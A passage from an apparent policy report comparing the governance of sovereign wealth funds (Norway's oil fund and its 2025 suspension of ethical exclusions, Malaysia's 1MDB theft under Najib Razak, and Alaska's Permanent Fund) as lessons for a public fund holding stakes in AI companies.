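| Finance ministry | The mandate: what the bank may buy and how much risk it may take | The prime minister |
| Norges Bank's Executive Board | The bank's internal rules, and who runs the fund | The cabinet |
| The fund's chief executive | Daily investment | The Executive Board, for five years, renewable once |
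| Supervisory Council | The bank's budget and auditor, and whether it follows the rules | Parliament |

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Governance model* describes the fund's mandate as general and based on principles. Decisions that matter for its overall risk go to parliament before they take effect. Within those limits, Norges Bank picks investments and votes the fund's shares without asking the ministry.

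Under the Central Bank Act, Norges Bank's Supervisory Council has 15 members, and parliament replaces or reappoints about half of them every two years. The council can see any information about the bank's affairs, but it can't challenge the board's investment decisions. In Hungary, central bank governor György Matolcsy used the independence that protected his interest-rate decisions to keep inspectors away from property deals. Norges Bank also handles both monetary policy and investments, but the law protects only its central banking from government orders, and its inspectors can examine everything.

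The council proved useful in 2020, when the Executive Board chose Nicolai Tangen, a hedge fund manager, to run the fund. Tangen planned to keep his stake in his old firm, and the council objected to the conflict of interest. Parliament's finance committee backed the council, and Tangen gave up the stake before he started.

Norway's rules on appointments are weaker than its reputation suggests. The Executive Board has nine members: the governor, two deputies and six outsiders. The law bars ministers, members of parliament and their close relatives. But the outsiders serve four-year terms, so a government that lasts four years appoints all six, a majority of the board. At the Fed, only two of the seven board seats come up in four years. The law also lists the grounds for dismissing the governor and deputies, but the list does not cover the outsiders.

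The law does not bar former politicians either. In February 2022 the Labour government named Jens Stoltenberg, a former Labour prime minister who was then leading NATO, as governor. Stoltenberg, who is now finance minister, would have chaired the board responsible for the fund, but he withdrew when NATO extended his term after Russia invaded Ukraine.

### What it would cost to reward a friend

Suppose a Norwegian prime minister wants the oil fund to buy a friend's failing shipyard. The fund may invest only outside Norway, so the prime minister would first have to ask parliament to change the law. The rule also has an economic purpose, because spending all the oil money at home would raise prices and strengthen the currency, which would hurt other exporters.

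The friend might also own a $500 million company listed in London. With few exceptions, the ministry's mandate limits the fund to 10% of the voting shares in any one company. So the fund could buy at most about $50 million of shares, and the friend would still need other investors. The prime minister can't order the purchase, so he would have to persuade the central bank's managers to make it.

Norges Bank publishes a list of the companies the fund owns shares in, so a journalist could find the purchase and ask who suggested it. Since 2021 the bank has also announced its votes five days before each shareholder meeting. If the friend needed the fund's vote in a takeover battle, the other shareholders would know how the fund planned to vote in time to object.

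Money can leave the fund only for the state budget, and only if parliament votes for it. The government also can't borrow to cover its budget while the fund has money in it, apart from short-term loans in special circumstances. Without that rule, a leader could run up debts against the fund without withdrawing anything. Turkey's wealth fund, by contrast, can borrow against its own assets.

A further rule limits how much parliament withdraws. Over time, governments should spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, currently estimated at 3% a year. The fund holds $2.2 trillion, so that is $66 billion a year. An extra $10 billion for the prime minister's favourite projects would raise the rate to about 3.5%, and the opposition would notice. But the rule is a political agreement with no legal force, and it allows governments to spend more in a recession.

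The prime minister's best option is therefore an ordinary subsidy in the state budget, which the fund's rules can't stop. Oil money pays for roughly a quarter of Norway's budget, and some of it surely goes to projects that politicians favour for electoral reasons. But the rules require politicians to ask for the money in public, in a budget that other parties can amend.

### Which companies the fund refuses to own

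The fund's main goal is the highest possible return at an acceptable risk, but it also tries to avoid companies that do serious harm. The government set up a Council on Ethics in 2004 to find them. Some companies are on its list for what they make, such as tobacco or nuclear weapons, and others for their conduct, such as corruption, severe pollution or helping to violate people's rights in war.

Until November 2025, the Council on Ethics investigated a company, usually gave it a chance to comment on a draft, and then advised Norges Bank whether to exclude it. The bank made the decision and published the reasons. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the council looked at 363 companies that year and recommended excluding only 17. At the end of the year, the fund was avoiding 115 companies on the council's advice and another 65 that the bank had excluded because of coal.

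A leader who controlled an exclusion list could use it to threaten companies that displeased him. Written criteria, a right to reply and published reasons make this harder, because the public can scrutinize an invented charge.

### Caterpillar and the suspension of exclusions

In June 2025 parliament rejected a proposal to make the fund sell its shares in companies that did business in the occupied Palestinian territories. In August, weeks before a general election, the press reported that the fund owned part of an Israeli company that serviced fighter-jet engines. Norges Bank sold many of the fund's Israeli shares. On August 25 it announced that it had excluded five Israeli banks and Caterpillar, an American company whose bulldozers Israeli forces had used to demolish Palestinian property.

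The American government objected, and Senator Lindsey Graham suggested retaliating with tariffs. The ADL, an American group that fights antisemitism, argued in *An analysis of the Government Pension Fund Global's application of ethical exclusion* that the fund singled out Israel.

A much more expensive problem for Norway was that the old rules might have forced the fund to sell some of its biggest investments in technology companies, according to IPE, a magazine for pension investors. In *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, the state broadcaster's economics reporter, Tollersrud (2026), described the welfare state as completely dependent on the fund's returns and asked whether Norway could still afford its ethical principles.

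On November 4, 2025, Stoltenberg won a majority in parliament for a pause. His minority government needed votes from the right because its usual partners on the left opposed him. ICAN Norge's *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?*, a timeline from a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, notes that parliament skipped the usual committee stage.

The ministry issued interim rules three days later. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025) says the council would keep investigating companies but stop recommending exclusions, and Norges Bank would stop excluding companies. The bank could still press companies to change, vote its shares and sell them within its ordinary mandate. Existing exclusions stayed in place, but the council's new findings about companies became private. Gjerde and Andreassen's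 *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst* (2026) reports that Cecilie Hellestveit, an expert on the law of war who left the council that month, thinks Norway has lost power to promote ethical investment.

A committee led by Svein Gjedrem, a former central bank governor, published its review on October 15, 2026. NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026) summarises the proposals. The council would still judge whether a company posed an unacceptable ethical risk, but Norges Bank alone would choose the response. It would normally try to change the company's behaviour first and exclude it only if that failed. The fund could invest in nuclear weapons producers from allied states that have signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The bank would keep publishing its reasons for excluding companies.

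*Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that the committee would also let financial considerations outweigh ethical ones in some cases. The committee argued that broad exclusions could reduce the fund's long-term returns.

The review has not settled the dispute. *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reported that the Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes Labour needs for its budget, attacked the nuclear proposal, as did some Labour politicians. The right-wing Progress Party welcomed it. The government will make its own proposal after a public consultation, and parliament will then decide.

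### Political interference or democratic control?

I think the suspension was mostly an exercise of democratic control. The fund belongs to the public, and parliament had approved the ethical rules, so it could also change them, and it voted openly. Stoltenberg did not dismiss anyone at the bank, order it to buy back Caterpillar shares or gain a personal say over which companies the fund owned. The suspension probably helped future pensioners and Norway's relations with Washington, rather than a politician's friends.

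The way parliament did it is more worrying. It changed the rules quickly, just as they looked likely to become expensive, and while a powerful foreign government was complaining. It also replaced a process that led to published reasons with private conversations between the council, the bank and companies. Stoltenberg told Fouche in May that having to publish a reason for selling created dilemmas, and it clearly does when the reason offends an ally. But if the bank sells a company's shares without explaining why, outsiders can't tell whether it acted on ethical grounds or as a political favour.

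The committee would restore the published reasons, but it would also let the bank alone choose the response. That is a weakness because Norges Bank's main job is to earn returns, which gives it a motive to go easy on a profitable company. Under the old system, the bank could still keep a company that the council had recommended excluding, but it had to reject the council's advice to do so. A fund with AI shares would have the same problem if its managers had to decide whether an unsafe but very profitable company had violated the fund's standards.

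### What the scorecards measure

Norway usually ranks at or near the top of sovereign wealth fund scorecards. Edwin Truman, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, created one of the best known. He asked 33 questions about each fund's structure, governance, transparency and behaviour, such as whether it publishes independent audits and who sets its strategy. Most of the answers come from public documents, so a fund that discloses a lot tends to do well.

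Turkey's wealth fund says it follows the Santiago Principles, a 24-point code that governments with sovereign wealth funds agreed in 2008 with help from the International Monetary Fund. Politicians in the United States and Europe were worried that foreign states would buy companies for political reasons, so the code asks funds to invest on financial grounds and to disclose how their managers are independent of the government that owns the fund. That reassures the countries where a fund invests, but it does less to protect the citizens whose money is being invested. The governments that drafted the code included Muammar Gaddafi's Libya and Equatorial Guinea, whose president had ruled since 1979.

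One man can also control a fund that scores well on transparency. Azerbaijan's oil fund has long done well on transparency rankings, although President Ilham Aliyev appoints its executive director and approves its supervisory board. Citizens can read the fund's accounts, but they can't vote Aliyev out in a fair election. The fund's rating, like the Turkish central bank's high score for legal independence, describes the rules and is little guide to whether anyone could enforce them against the president.

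The evidence is better for one safeguard, keeping politicians off the board. In *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (2013), Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar studied direct investments by 29 funds. Funds with politicians involved in their management were more likely to invest at home. They also tended to buy into industries where share prices were high relative to profits, and those valuations then tended to fall. Funds that used outside managers were more likely to invest abroad and to buy at lower valuations.

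This doesn't prove that the politicians caused the bad investments. A government that wants its fund to develop the local economy may both put ministers on the board and tell the fund to invest at home. The study also doesn't measure capture by an autocrat. There is little direct evidence that a high score predicts whether a fund will withstand a leader who tries to take it over, partly because few high-scoring funds have faced one. A sudden drop in disclosure may be a more useful warning than the score. By that standard, Norway's decision to stop publishing the council's findings deserved the criticism it received.

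### Norway before the oil

When prospectors found Norway's first large oil field in 1969, the country had been a parliamentary democracy since 1884. It had competitive parties, trusted courts and a professional civil service before it created its oil fund. *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) found that natural resources slowed growth in countries with weak institutions, but not in countries with strong ones. Norway's success may therefore owe more to its institutions than to the design of its fund.

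Many of the fund's protections depend on political habits. Parliament can change the fund's law by an ordinary majority, and the ministry can rewrite the mandate. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, contrasts Norway's continuing political disputes with Canada's pension board, whose governing law cannot change without broad agreement among the federal government and the provinces.

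Norway's party system makes up for much of this. No party has won a majority in parliament since 1961, so a prime minister who wants to change the fund's law must persuade at least one other party. That party will want something in return and may expose a scheme that benefits only the prime minister. When Stoltenberg could not persuade his allies on the left to suspend the ethical exclusions, he had to win over his opponents on the right. In the United States, the president's party often controls both houses of Congress. If an American fund copied Norway's laws, changing them would still require the legislature's consent, but that consent would be easier to get than in Norway.

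### Small stakes abroad, large stakes at home

The fund owned shares in 7,201 companies at the end of 2025. The Jerusalem Post put the fund's share of the world's listed companies at 1.5% in 2024. The fund typically owns far too little of a company to decide who runs it, and few of these companies employ many Norwegian voters. So even a Norwegian autocrat would struggle to make a company it invests in fire a journalist, move a factory or build a surveillance system.

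An AI fund would instead hold large stakes in a few domestic companies. An American fund that invested only abroad could not own OpenAI or Anthropic. The 10% cap would permit the 5% stakes that Altman reportedly suggested, but not the 50% stakes in the Sanders bill. The share price may barely move if Norway sells 1% of a company, but if a fund holding half of a $1 trillion AI company threatens to put its $500 billion of shares on the market, the directors will listen to its demands.

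Norway also has a smaller fund that invests at home, the Government Pension Fund Norway. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Governance Framework* describes an arrangement similar to the oil fund's, in which the ministry writes a general mandate and a separate manager, Folketrygdfondet, makes the investments. The fund shows that a well-governed country can hold domestic shares at arm's length, but it is only about a fiftieth of the size of the oil fund and can own no more than 15% of a Norwegian company.

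The closest Norwegian parallel to a large AI stake is Equinor, the national oil company. The state owns 67% of it, and a ministry holds those shares, with their votes, outside the oil fund. The fund's law requires Equinor's dividends to go to the fund, where the rules on spending and foreign investment apply to them. These safeguards therefore cover the state's income from Equinor but not its control of the company. Ministers don't sit on Equinor's board, and by convention the state acts through shareholder meetings, but a government that wanted to replace the directors would have the votes to do it.

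An American government could fairly easily copy half of this arrangement by putting dividends from AI shares into a fund that invests abroad, pays out money only through the budget and publishes what it owns. That would make the money much harder to use for patronage. But the government would still have to decide who votes the AI shares, and the oil fund offers little guidance on that, because Norway's government kept the votes in its largest company.

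## Malaysia's 1MDB: how a prime minister captured a state fund

Investigators say associates of Najib Razak, Malaysia's prime minister from 2009 to 2018, stole at least $4.5 billion from 1Malaysia Development Berhad (1MDB), a state fund he set up soon after taking office. A Norwegian prime minister who wanted the oil fund to help a friend would have to win over parliament or the central bank, but Najib needed the cooperation of far fewer people. He is now serving one sentence for corruption and appealing against another.

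### One man in three offices

1MDB began in February 2009 as the Terengganu Investment Authority, which belonged to the oil-producing state of Terengganu. Najib became prime minister that April and turned it into a federal body, with the stated aim of developing the economy. Like Turkey's wealth fund, it had no surplus to invest. It started with 5 billion ringgit from a federally guaranteed Islamic bond, then borrowed much more.

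The finance ministry owned all of 1MDB's shares. Najib was finance minister as well as prime minister, so he acted for the only shareholder. He also chaired the fund's advisory board until 2016, as Dawn notes. Clause 75 of the founding articles left investment policy to a separate board of directors, according to Malay Mail (2015), but Article 117 required the prime minister's written approval for major decisions. A retired official testified that these included choosing directors and senior managers, and making investments that might affect the government's guarantees (The Edge, *Former MoF official says 1MDB clause which gave Najib power*). She said that no other company the ministry owned had the clause.

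A rule like this can look like a safeguard. Shahrol Halmi, the fund's first chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in 2015 that it protected the government, which had guaranteed the bond (Malaysiakini's *Ex-CEO*). But at Najib's trial, he said the idea came from Low Taek Jho, a financier known as Jho Low who held no post at 1MDB (Hong and Achariam, 2019, *Jho Low changed 1MDB constitution to give Najib ‘absolute power’, court hears*).

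Shahrol also testified that nobody invoked Article 117, because the directors made all the decisions (The Star, *PM's approval in 1MDB's MAA Article 117 was never invoked, court told*, 2020). Najib's lawyer argued that the clause was not unusual and pointed to the prime minister's wide powers over Petronas, the national oil company (Newswav, *Ex-1MDB CEO*).

A prime minister's veto can influence a board even if he never uses it. Directors who know he can replace them have a strong reason to find out what he wants before they vote, and if a friend of his tells them, there may be no letter for investigators to find. Requiring a second signature helps only if the signer isn't the person most likely to misuse the money.

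### How the money left the fund

In September 2009, 1MDB's directors agreed to put $1 billion into the fund's first large deal, a joint venture with PetroSaudi, a little-known oil company. The US Justice Department says that $700 million of this went instead to Good Star, a Seychelles company that Low controlled, and that another $330 million followed in 2011. According to Bernama's *Judge* (2026), a report on the High Court's written judgment, Najib approved the venture, telephoned 1MDB's chairman while the board was considering it, and endorsed the cabinet papers needed to release the money. The judge concluded that the transfers would not have happened without Najib's authority.

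Goldman Sachs, the American investment bank, then sold three bonds for 1MDB in 2012 and 2013, raising $6.5 billion and earning about $600 million in fees. 1MDB said the first two would pay for power stations. According to the Justice Department, about $1.4 billion of the proceeds went to a company in the British Virgin Islands whose name closely copied that of a firm owned by Abu Dhabi's government. A bank clerk who saw the name on a payment might well have thought the money was going to the government's firm.

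The third bond, in March 2013, was supposed to finance a new business district in Kuala Lumpur. Much of the money passed through Tanore, a company with an account in Singapore, and within days $681 million reached Najib's personal account. Malaysia held a general election that May. In August Najib sent $620 million back to Tanore.

| Source of the money | Diverted from 1MDB, according to the US Justice Department | Reached Najib's accounts, according to the High Court |
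|---|---|---|
| PetroSaudi venture, 2009–2011 | Over $1 billion | 61 million ringgit |
| Two Goldman bonds, 2012 | About $1.4 billion | 91 million ringgit |
| Third Goldman bond, 2013 | Over $1.2 billion | 2,081 million ringgit |
| Bank loans, 2014 | $850 million | 50 million ringgit |

The High Court's figures add up to 2.28 billion ringgit, or a little over $700 million, which matches the total of the charges listed in Focus Malaysia's *1MDB verdict*. That is about a sixth of the amount the Justice Department says was diverted. Much of the rest paid for other people's property, jewellery, a superyacht and the film *The Wolf of Wall Street*.

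About 91% of the money in Najib's accounts arrived in the weeks before the election. The *Wall Street Journal* also reported in 2015 that 1MDB had overpaid a company for power plants, and that the company then donated to a charity that helped Najib's campaign. If this is right, the fund's money bought political support as well as luxuries, without a vote in parliament on the spending.

### Directors and auditors who objected

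1MDB's first chairman, Mohd Bakke Salleh, resigned within weeks of the PetroSaudi deal, after learning that most of the money had not gone where the board had sent it. Another director left soon afterwards. Both did what a conscientious director should do, but they left quietly, and the board continued with more compliant members. A rule requiring departing directors to give parliament their reasons would have imposed almost no burden and might have exposed the fraud before Goldman sold any of 1MDB's bonds.

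1MDB replaced its outside auditors twice. It dropped Ernst & Young in 2010, before the firm had signed any of the fund's accounts. KPMG signed three sets but then questioned an investment of about $2.3 billion in the Cayman Islands, and 1MDB replaced it with Deloitte. Deloitte approved the next two sets, then said in 2016 that nobody should rely on them. A company that can choose its own auditor can keep replacing firms until one approves its accounts, even if every firm it hires is reputable.

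Large transfers abroad needed approval from Bank Negara, the central bank. Euromoney's *First judgment on 1MDB and Najib* recounts how the bank's governor, Zeti Akhtar Aziz, fought the attorney-general and the finance ministry, which Najib ran, over 1MDB between 2013 and 2015. The bank eventually revoked permission for about $1.8 billion of 1MDB's investments abroad, but by then the money had gone. Euromoney also notes that it remains unclear how much Zeti knew about the money in Najib's own accounts.

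### The last week of July 2015

By early 2015 1MDB owed about 42 billion ringgit and was struggling to repay its loans. The auditor-general, parliament's public accounts committee and a task force of police, prosecutors, anti-corruption officers and central bankers began to investigate. On July 2 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Malaysian investigators had traced nearly $700 million to Najib's accounts. By the end of the month he had disrupted most of these inquiries.

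On July 28 the government announced that the attorney-general, Abdul Gani Patail, had left office for health reasons. He had been helping to lead the task force, which soon ceased to exist. Malaysia's attorney-general advises the government and also decides whom to prosecute, but he had no protection against removal by the prime minister. The next attorney-general, Mohamed Apandi Ali, cleared Najib in January 2016, saying the money was a gift from the Saudi royal family. Malaysia's judges later showed that they were willing to convict a prime minister, but they could not try a case until a prosecutor brought one.

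Najib halted the parliamentary inquiry for months by making the chairman of the public accounts committee a deputy minister and giving government jobs to three other members. None of them could stay on the committee, so it had to suspend its hearings. The committee's report in April 2016 criticised 1MDB's management and recommended removing the prime minister's powers under Article 117, but it did not accuse him of wrongdoing. Opposition members complained that the new chairman had deleted a passage identifying Low as Good Star's owner.

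Officials removed some passages from the auditor-general's report, including one that said Low had attended a 1MDB board meeting. The government then classified the edited report as an official secret, and voters could not read it until Najib had lost office. Prosecutors later charged Najib with tampering with the report, but a court acquitted him in 2023.

The government also suspended two newspapers belonging to The Edge for three months and blocked Sarawak Report, a London-based website that had published leaked PetroSaudi documents. A court lifted the newspapers' suspension that September. Sarawak Report's readers could still find its articles elsewhere, and its editor was beyond the reach of Malaysian police.

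On the day the attorney-general left, Najib also dismissed his deputy, Muhyiddin Yassin, who had publicly asked for answers about 1MDB. The rest of the ruling party, the United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), mostly stayed loyal. UMNO was founded decades before Najib led it, so it was hardly the kind of personal party that Frantz and colleagues found dangerous to central banks. An old party can also fail to restrain its leader, particularly when he hands out the jobs and the campaign money.

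The High Court later treated some of these events as evidence of guilt. It found that Najib had disbanded the task force and tried to persuade Zeti to issue a statement clearing him (Malay Mail, 2026). Najib had called the disbanding an administrative matter.

Most of what Najib Razak did in July 2015 required no new law. He used ordinary powers to appoint, promote and dismiss people, and each inquiry depended on someone whose job he could change. An AI fund's investigators, as well as its trustees, would need protection, and investigators would need it against promotion by the president almost as much as against dismissal.

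### Dollars in foreign banks

Xavier Justo, a former PetroSaudi employee, leaked a huge archive of company emails to journalists, and somebody with access to the Malaysian inquiry leaked the records of Najib's accounts. The leaks didn't force Najib from office, but investigators in other countries learned from them where to look.

At least six countries opened inquiries, according to Dawn. Singapore jailed several bankers and in 2016 closed the local branches of two Swiss private banks. Malaysia refused Switzerland's request for help. In July 2016 the US Justice Department filed its first complaints, asking courts to seize more than $1 billion in assets that it said the conspirators had bought with 1MDB's money. The complaints referred to Najib only as "Malaysian Official 1", according to The Vibes.

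American prosecutors could act because 1MDB had borrowed in dollars. Banks settle most dollar payments through accounts in the United States, so even a transfer from Kuala Lumpur to Zurich can leave a record in New York and give an American court authority over the transfer. The prosecutors also used civil forfeiture, which is a lawsuit against property rather than a person. They could sue for a mansion in Los Angeles without arresting its owner or getting cooperation from Malaysia's attorney-general.

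Najib could replace Malaysia's attorney-general but not the US attorney general. Foreign jurisdiction is therefore a strong check on a small country's leader who steals in another country's currency, but even then it has limits. After the US filed its complaints, Najib stayed in office for almost two years, and President Trump received him at the White House in September 2017.

An American AI fund could expect much less help from abroad. The United States controls the dollar system, and the president appoints the attorney general who would have to investigate. Foreign regulators might fine a company or restrict its sales in their own countries, but they could not remove an American fund's trustees, just as the European Union's sanctions did not remove the trustees in Hungary.

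### The election that reopened the case

UMNO and its allies had governed Malaysia since independence in 1957. In the weeks before the election of May 2018, parliament redrew constituencies in the government's favour and passed a law against "fake news", but the opposition still won. *Malaysia's king allows former leader Najib to serve rest of his graft* (Ng, 2026) attributes the result to national outrage over 1MDB, although an unpopular sales tax also hurt the government. When Najib sacked his deputy Muhyiddin, a critic within UMNO, he gave the opposition a leader who knew how to appeal to UMNO's voters.

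The new government barred Najib from leaving the country, declassified the audit and replaced the attorney-general. Prosecutors first charged him over SRC International, a former 1MDB unit, from which 42 million ringgit had reached his accounts. In July 2020 the High Court sentenced him to 12 years in prison. By then his party, UMNO, was back in government through a new alliance. The country's top court unanimously upheld the conviction in August 2022 (Fortune, 2022), when the prime minister was from UMNO. That judges ruled against him while his own party was in government is good evidence that Najib had captured the prosecutors but not the courts.

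The main trial took six years. On December 26, 2025, Judge Collin Lawrence Sequerah convicted Najib of four counts of abuse of power and 21 of money laundering. He sentenced him to another 15 years in prison, fined him 11.4 billion ringgit (about $2.8 billion), and ordered him to pay a further 2.08 billion ringgit. *Malaysia* (2025), by the democracy monitor International IDEA, called the verdict a landmark for the independence of the country's courts.

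### Was Najib deceived?

Najib says that Low and 1MDB's managers misled him, and that he believed the money in his accounts came from the Saudi royal family. He has apologised for letting the scandal happen while he was in charge, but denies any crime. Low, whose whereabouts are unknown, also denies wrongdoing.

Najib's defence has some basis. Saudi Arabia's foreign minister said in 2016 that the money was "a genuine donation", according to The Irish Times' *Former Malaysia PM Najib Razak sentenced to 12 years and fined €42m*. Nobody produced a written order from Najib under Article 117. The conclusion that Low acted for him is largely inferred, partly from the testimony of managers who had reasons to shift the blame.

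Two trial judges rejected Najib's claim that the money was a Saudi donation. In the SRC case, the judge said Najib could have asked the Saudi government about the donation himself, and described his attitude as "willful blindness" (Fortune (2020)). Sequerah, the second judge, found that the letters supposedly confirming the donations were probably forgeries. Najib admitted that the letters had not come directly from the donors and that he had never officially told his cabinet about the money. Malaysian investigators who travelled to Riyadh could not authenticate the letters. The bank records showed a trail from 1MDB's bonds through Tanore to Najib's account, and the $620 million he returned went back to Tanore (The Vibes).

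The judge also asked why Najib never acted against Low, even after the scandal broke. Low had been present at critical stages of 1MDB's deals and had gone on yacht holidays with Najib's family. According to The Star's *Najib no country bumpkin, improbable he was deceived, says Justice Sequerah* (2026), the judge reasoned that a man of Najib's education and experience could not have been so ignorant of what was going on around him. This argument is weaker evidence than the bank records, because clever people do fall for frauds.

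Najib's claim that Low deceived him, even if true, does little to defend 1MDB's design. The finance minister was supposed to supervise the fund on behalf of the public, and the prime minister was supposed to approve its largest deals. Najib held both posts, so Low could get past both checks by deceiving him alone.

### A pardon, an appeal and an unpaid debt

In January 2024 a pardons board chaired by the king halved Najib's sentence in the SRC case to six years and cut his fine from 210 million ringgit to 50 million. A court will rule on January 7, 2027, on whether the Malaysian Bar, which represents lawyers, may challenge the board's decision (The Star's *Jan 7 set for decision on Malaysian Bar's appeal* (2026)).

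In September 2026 the current king granted Najib a further pardon that let him serve the rest of his sentence at home if he paid the fine. UMNO, now part of Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim's coalition, paid it for him on November 6. The attorney-general delayed Najib's transfer on legal grounds, and the king objected, according to The New Indian Express' *Malaysia court re-orders house arrest for ex-PM Najib* (2026). Four days later a judge issued a new order, and Najib went home.

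Najib's house arrest lasts until August 23, 2028, when his 15-year sentence is due to begin (AsiaOne, *Home Ministry says ready to carry out Najib's house arrest*, 2026). In October a court refused to suspend that sentence (CNA, *Malaysia court denies ex-PM Najib Razak's request to suspend 15-year jail sentence*, 2026). On December 2 the Court of Appeal gave his lawyers 90 more days to file their petition of appeal because the case record runs to about 50,000 pages (Free Malaysia Today, *Najib granted 90-day extension to file petition of appeal in 1MDB case*, 2026).

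Tan (2026), in *Why the Najib Factor Continues to Represent a Gaping Wound*, sees a lack of political will to deal with corruption throughout the system. The pardons show how, without that will, a convicted leader whose party is still useful to the government may be released early. American presidents can pardon federal crimes on their own, so the threat of prosecution would do little to deter trustees from misusing an AI fund on a president's behalf.

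Malaysia has recovered a good deal of money, much of it from the firms that served 1MDB. In 2020 Goldman agreed to a $3.9 billion settlement, made up of $2.5 billion in cash and a guarantee that Malaysia would recover at least $1.4 billion in assets. AmBank, the Malaysian bank that held Najib's accounts, paid about $700 million. KPMG and Deloitte paid about $80 million each. By August 2021 the United States had returned more than $1.2 billion. These sums total about $4.5 billion, excluding Goldman's guarantee, which overlaps with the seized assets.

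That is roughly what investigators say the conspirators took, but Malaysia also had to pay fees and years of interest on the borrowing. About 13 billion ringgit of 1MDB's debt was still outstanding in December 2025, according to Malay Mail. In 2022, a Malaysian court ordered Low and his father to pay more than $3.7 billion. 1MDB won that judgment without a full trial and has asked to set it aside so that it can seek wider remedies. In October 2026, the Court of Appeal ordered a new hearing of that request (AsiaOne's *Court of Appeal revives 1MDB bid to challenge US$3.7b judgment* (2026)).

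### Stealing from a fund and steering a company

1MDB is strong evidence that a leader who controls a fund's owner, its board and the country's prosecutors can steal from the fund for years, even while respectable banks and auditors work for it. It also suggests that nobody should hold certain offices at the same time, as one person does at Turkey's wealth fund.

The case is much less informative about control rights. 1MDB owned power stations and land, but it was useful to the conspirators mainly because it could borrow money. Najib used his powers as prime minister to protect the fund, but no court has found that he used its companies to spy on opponents or silence critics. 1MDB also owned nothing comparable to a leading AI developer.

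A leader who misused the state's votes in an AI company would also leave fewer traces. Stolen money has to be moved, and the money taken from 1MDB went through banks that kept records. A trustee can vote to replace a chief executive, or to change whose instructions a model follows, without moving any money, and there may be nothing for a foreign court to seize.

Theft also eventually left 1MDB short of cash, and its trouble repaying the billions it had borrowed helped bring in investigators. A fund that owned shares in profitable AI companies could keep paying dividends even while a president directed its votes. Its accounts would balance, so auditors would also need to examine how it voted and who had asked for those votes.

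## Alaska and Canada: constitutional locks, dividends and shared consent

Alaska and Canada each have a large public fund that no single leader can spend at will. Alaska's constitution bars politicians from spending the state's oil savings, and the state pays residents a yearly dividend from the earnings. OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund draws on that model. In Canada, the federal government can't change the rules of the national pension fund unless most provinces agree.

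### The money Alaska cannot spend

In 1976 Alaska was about to receive a lot of oil money. Governor Jay Hammond wanted to save part of it for later generations and stop politicians from wasting it. But the state constitution banned earmarking revenue for particular purposes, because its framers had wanted elected politicians to reconsider all spending each year. Hammond therefore needed an amendment, and voters approved one by 75,588 votes to 38,518, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska Ballot Proposition 2, Permanent Fund Amendment (1976)*.

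An amendment to Alaska's constitution sends at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties and some related income to the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may use this money, the fund's principal, only for investments that produce income. To spend the principal, politicians would need another amendment, which requires approval from two thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters.

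The fund's earnings have much less protection, because they go into a separate reserve that the legislature can spend by an ordinary majority. In 2018 the legislature limited yearly withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's average value, but it can exceed that limit, as Norway's parliament can exceed its own spending rule.

Legislators can also let inflation erode the principal without withdrawing any of it. At 3% inflation, $100 in ten years will buy only what $74 buys now. To prevent this, Alaska has usually moved some earnings into the principal. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that the state has made no such transfer for two years running.

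### A dividend that needs a yearly vote

In 1980 Alaska's legislature planned to pay larger dividends to people who had lived in the state longer. The US Supreme Court ruled that this denied newcomers equal treatment, so the first dividends, in 1982, were $1,000 for everyone eligible.

A formula in state law sets the dividend. Each eligible resident's share is 21% of the fund's net income over the past five years, halved and then divided by the number of eligible residents. If the fund earned $25 billion in five years, 21% would be $5.25 billion, and half of that would be $2.625 billion. With 600,000 recipients, each would get $4,375.

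In 2016, with oil prices low, legislators approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and each resident received $1,022. Overriding a spending veto takes the votes of three quarters of Alaska's legislators, and the legislature did not hold a vote.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The 1976 amendment sends the fund's income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". They argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the money should reach residents automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto.

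The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* in 2017. The judges held that the amendment lifted the ban on earmarking only for money going into the fund, not for money coming out. They found no sign that voters in 1976 had meant to give legislators such sweeping power. Hammond had not suggested it even in his newspaper column urging people to vote for the amendment.

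Alaska's dividend competes with schools and roads in every budget. The governor can cut it by veto but cannot raise it without the legislature. The Alaska Legislature's *SJR 23*, a proposed constitutional amendment, would have the state pay dividends without a yearly vote.

### What voters defended

Supporters of dividends expect people who get a cheque every autumn to punish any politician who raids the fund that pays for it. Alaska offers some evidence for this. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. Governor Bill Walker, who had cut the dividend with a veto, abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends. But Walker's running mate had just resigned over inappropriate remarks, so the veto was not his only problem.

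Even so, Alaskans have protected the payment's existence better than its size. The legislature now picks an amount each year instead of following the formula. In 2026 it chose $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs for nearly 600,000 people, or about $720 million in total, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). By comparison, Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026) puts the fund's latest yearly transfer to the state at $3.8 billion, about two thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely.

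Voters have reasons to accept a smaller dividend. Alaska has no state income tax or general sales tax, so paying the full dividend could mean new taxes or worse schools. Walker, who ran for governor again in 2026, proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 to each recipient (Stone, 2026, *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program*). With 600,000 recipients, that would cost about $6 billion.

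### What voters did not defend

Alaska's governor appoints all six trustees of the corporation that manages the fund. Two must be cabinet members. The other four serve four-year terms, with one ending each year. A new governor can therefore appoint a majority of the board within two years and all of it within four.

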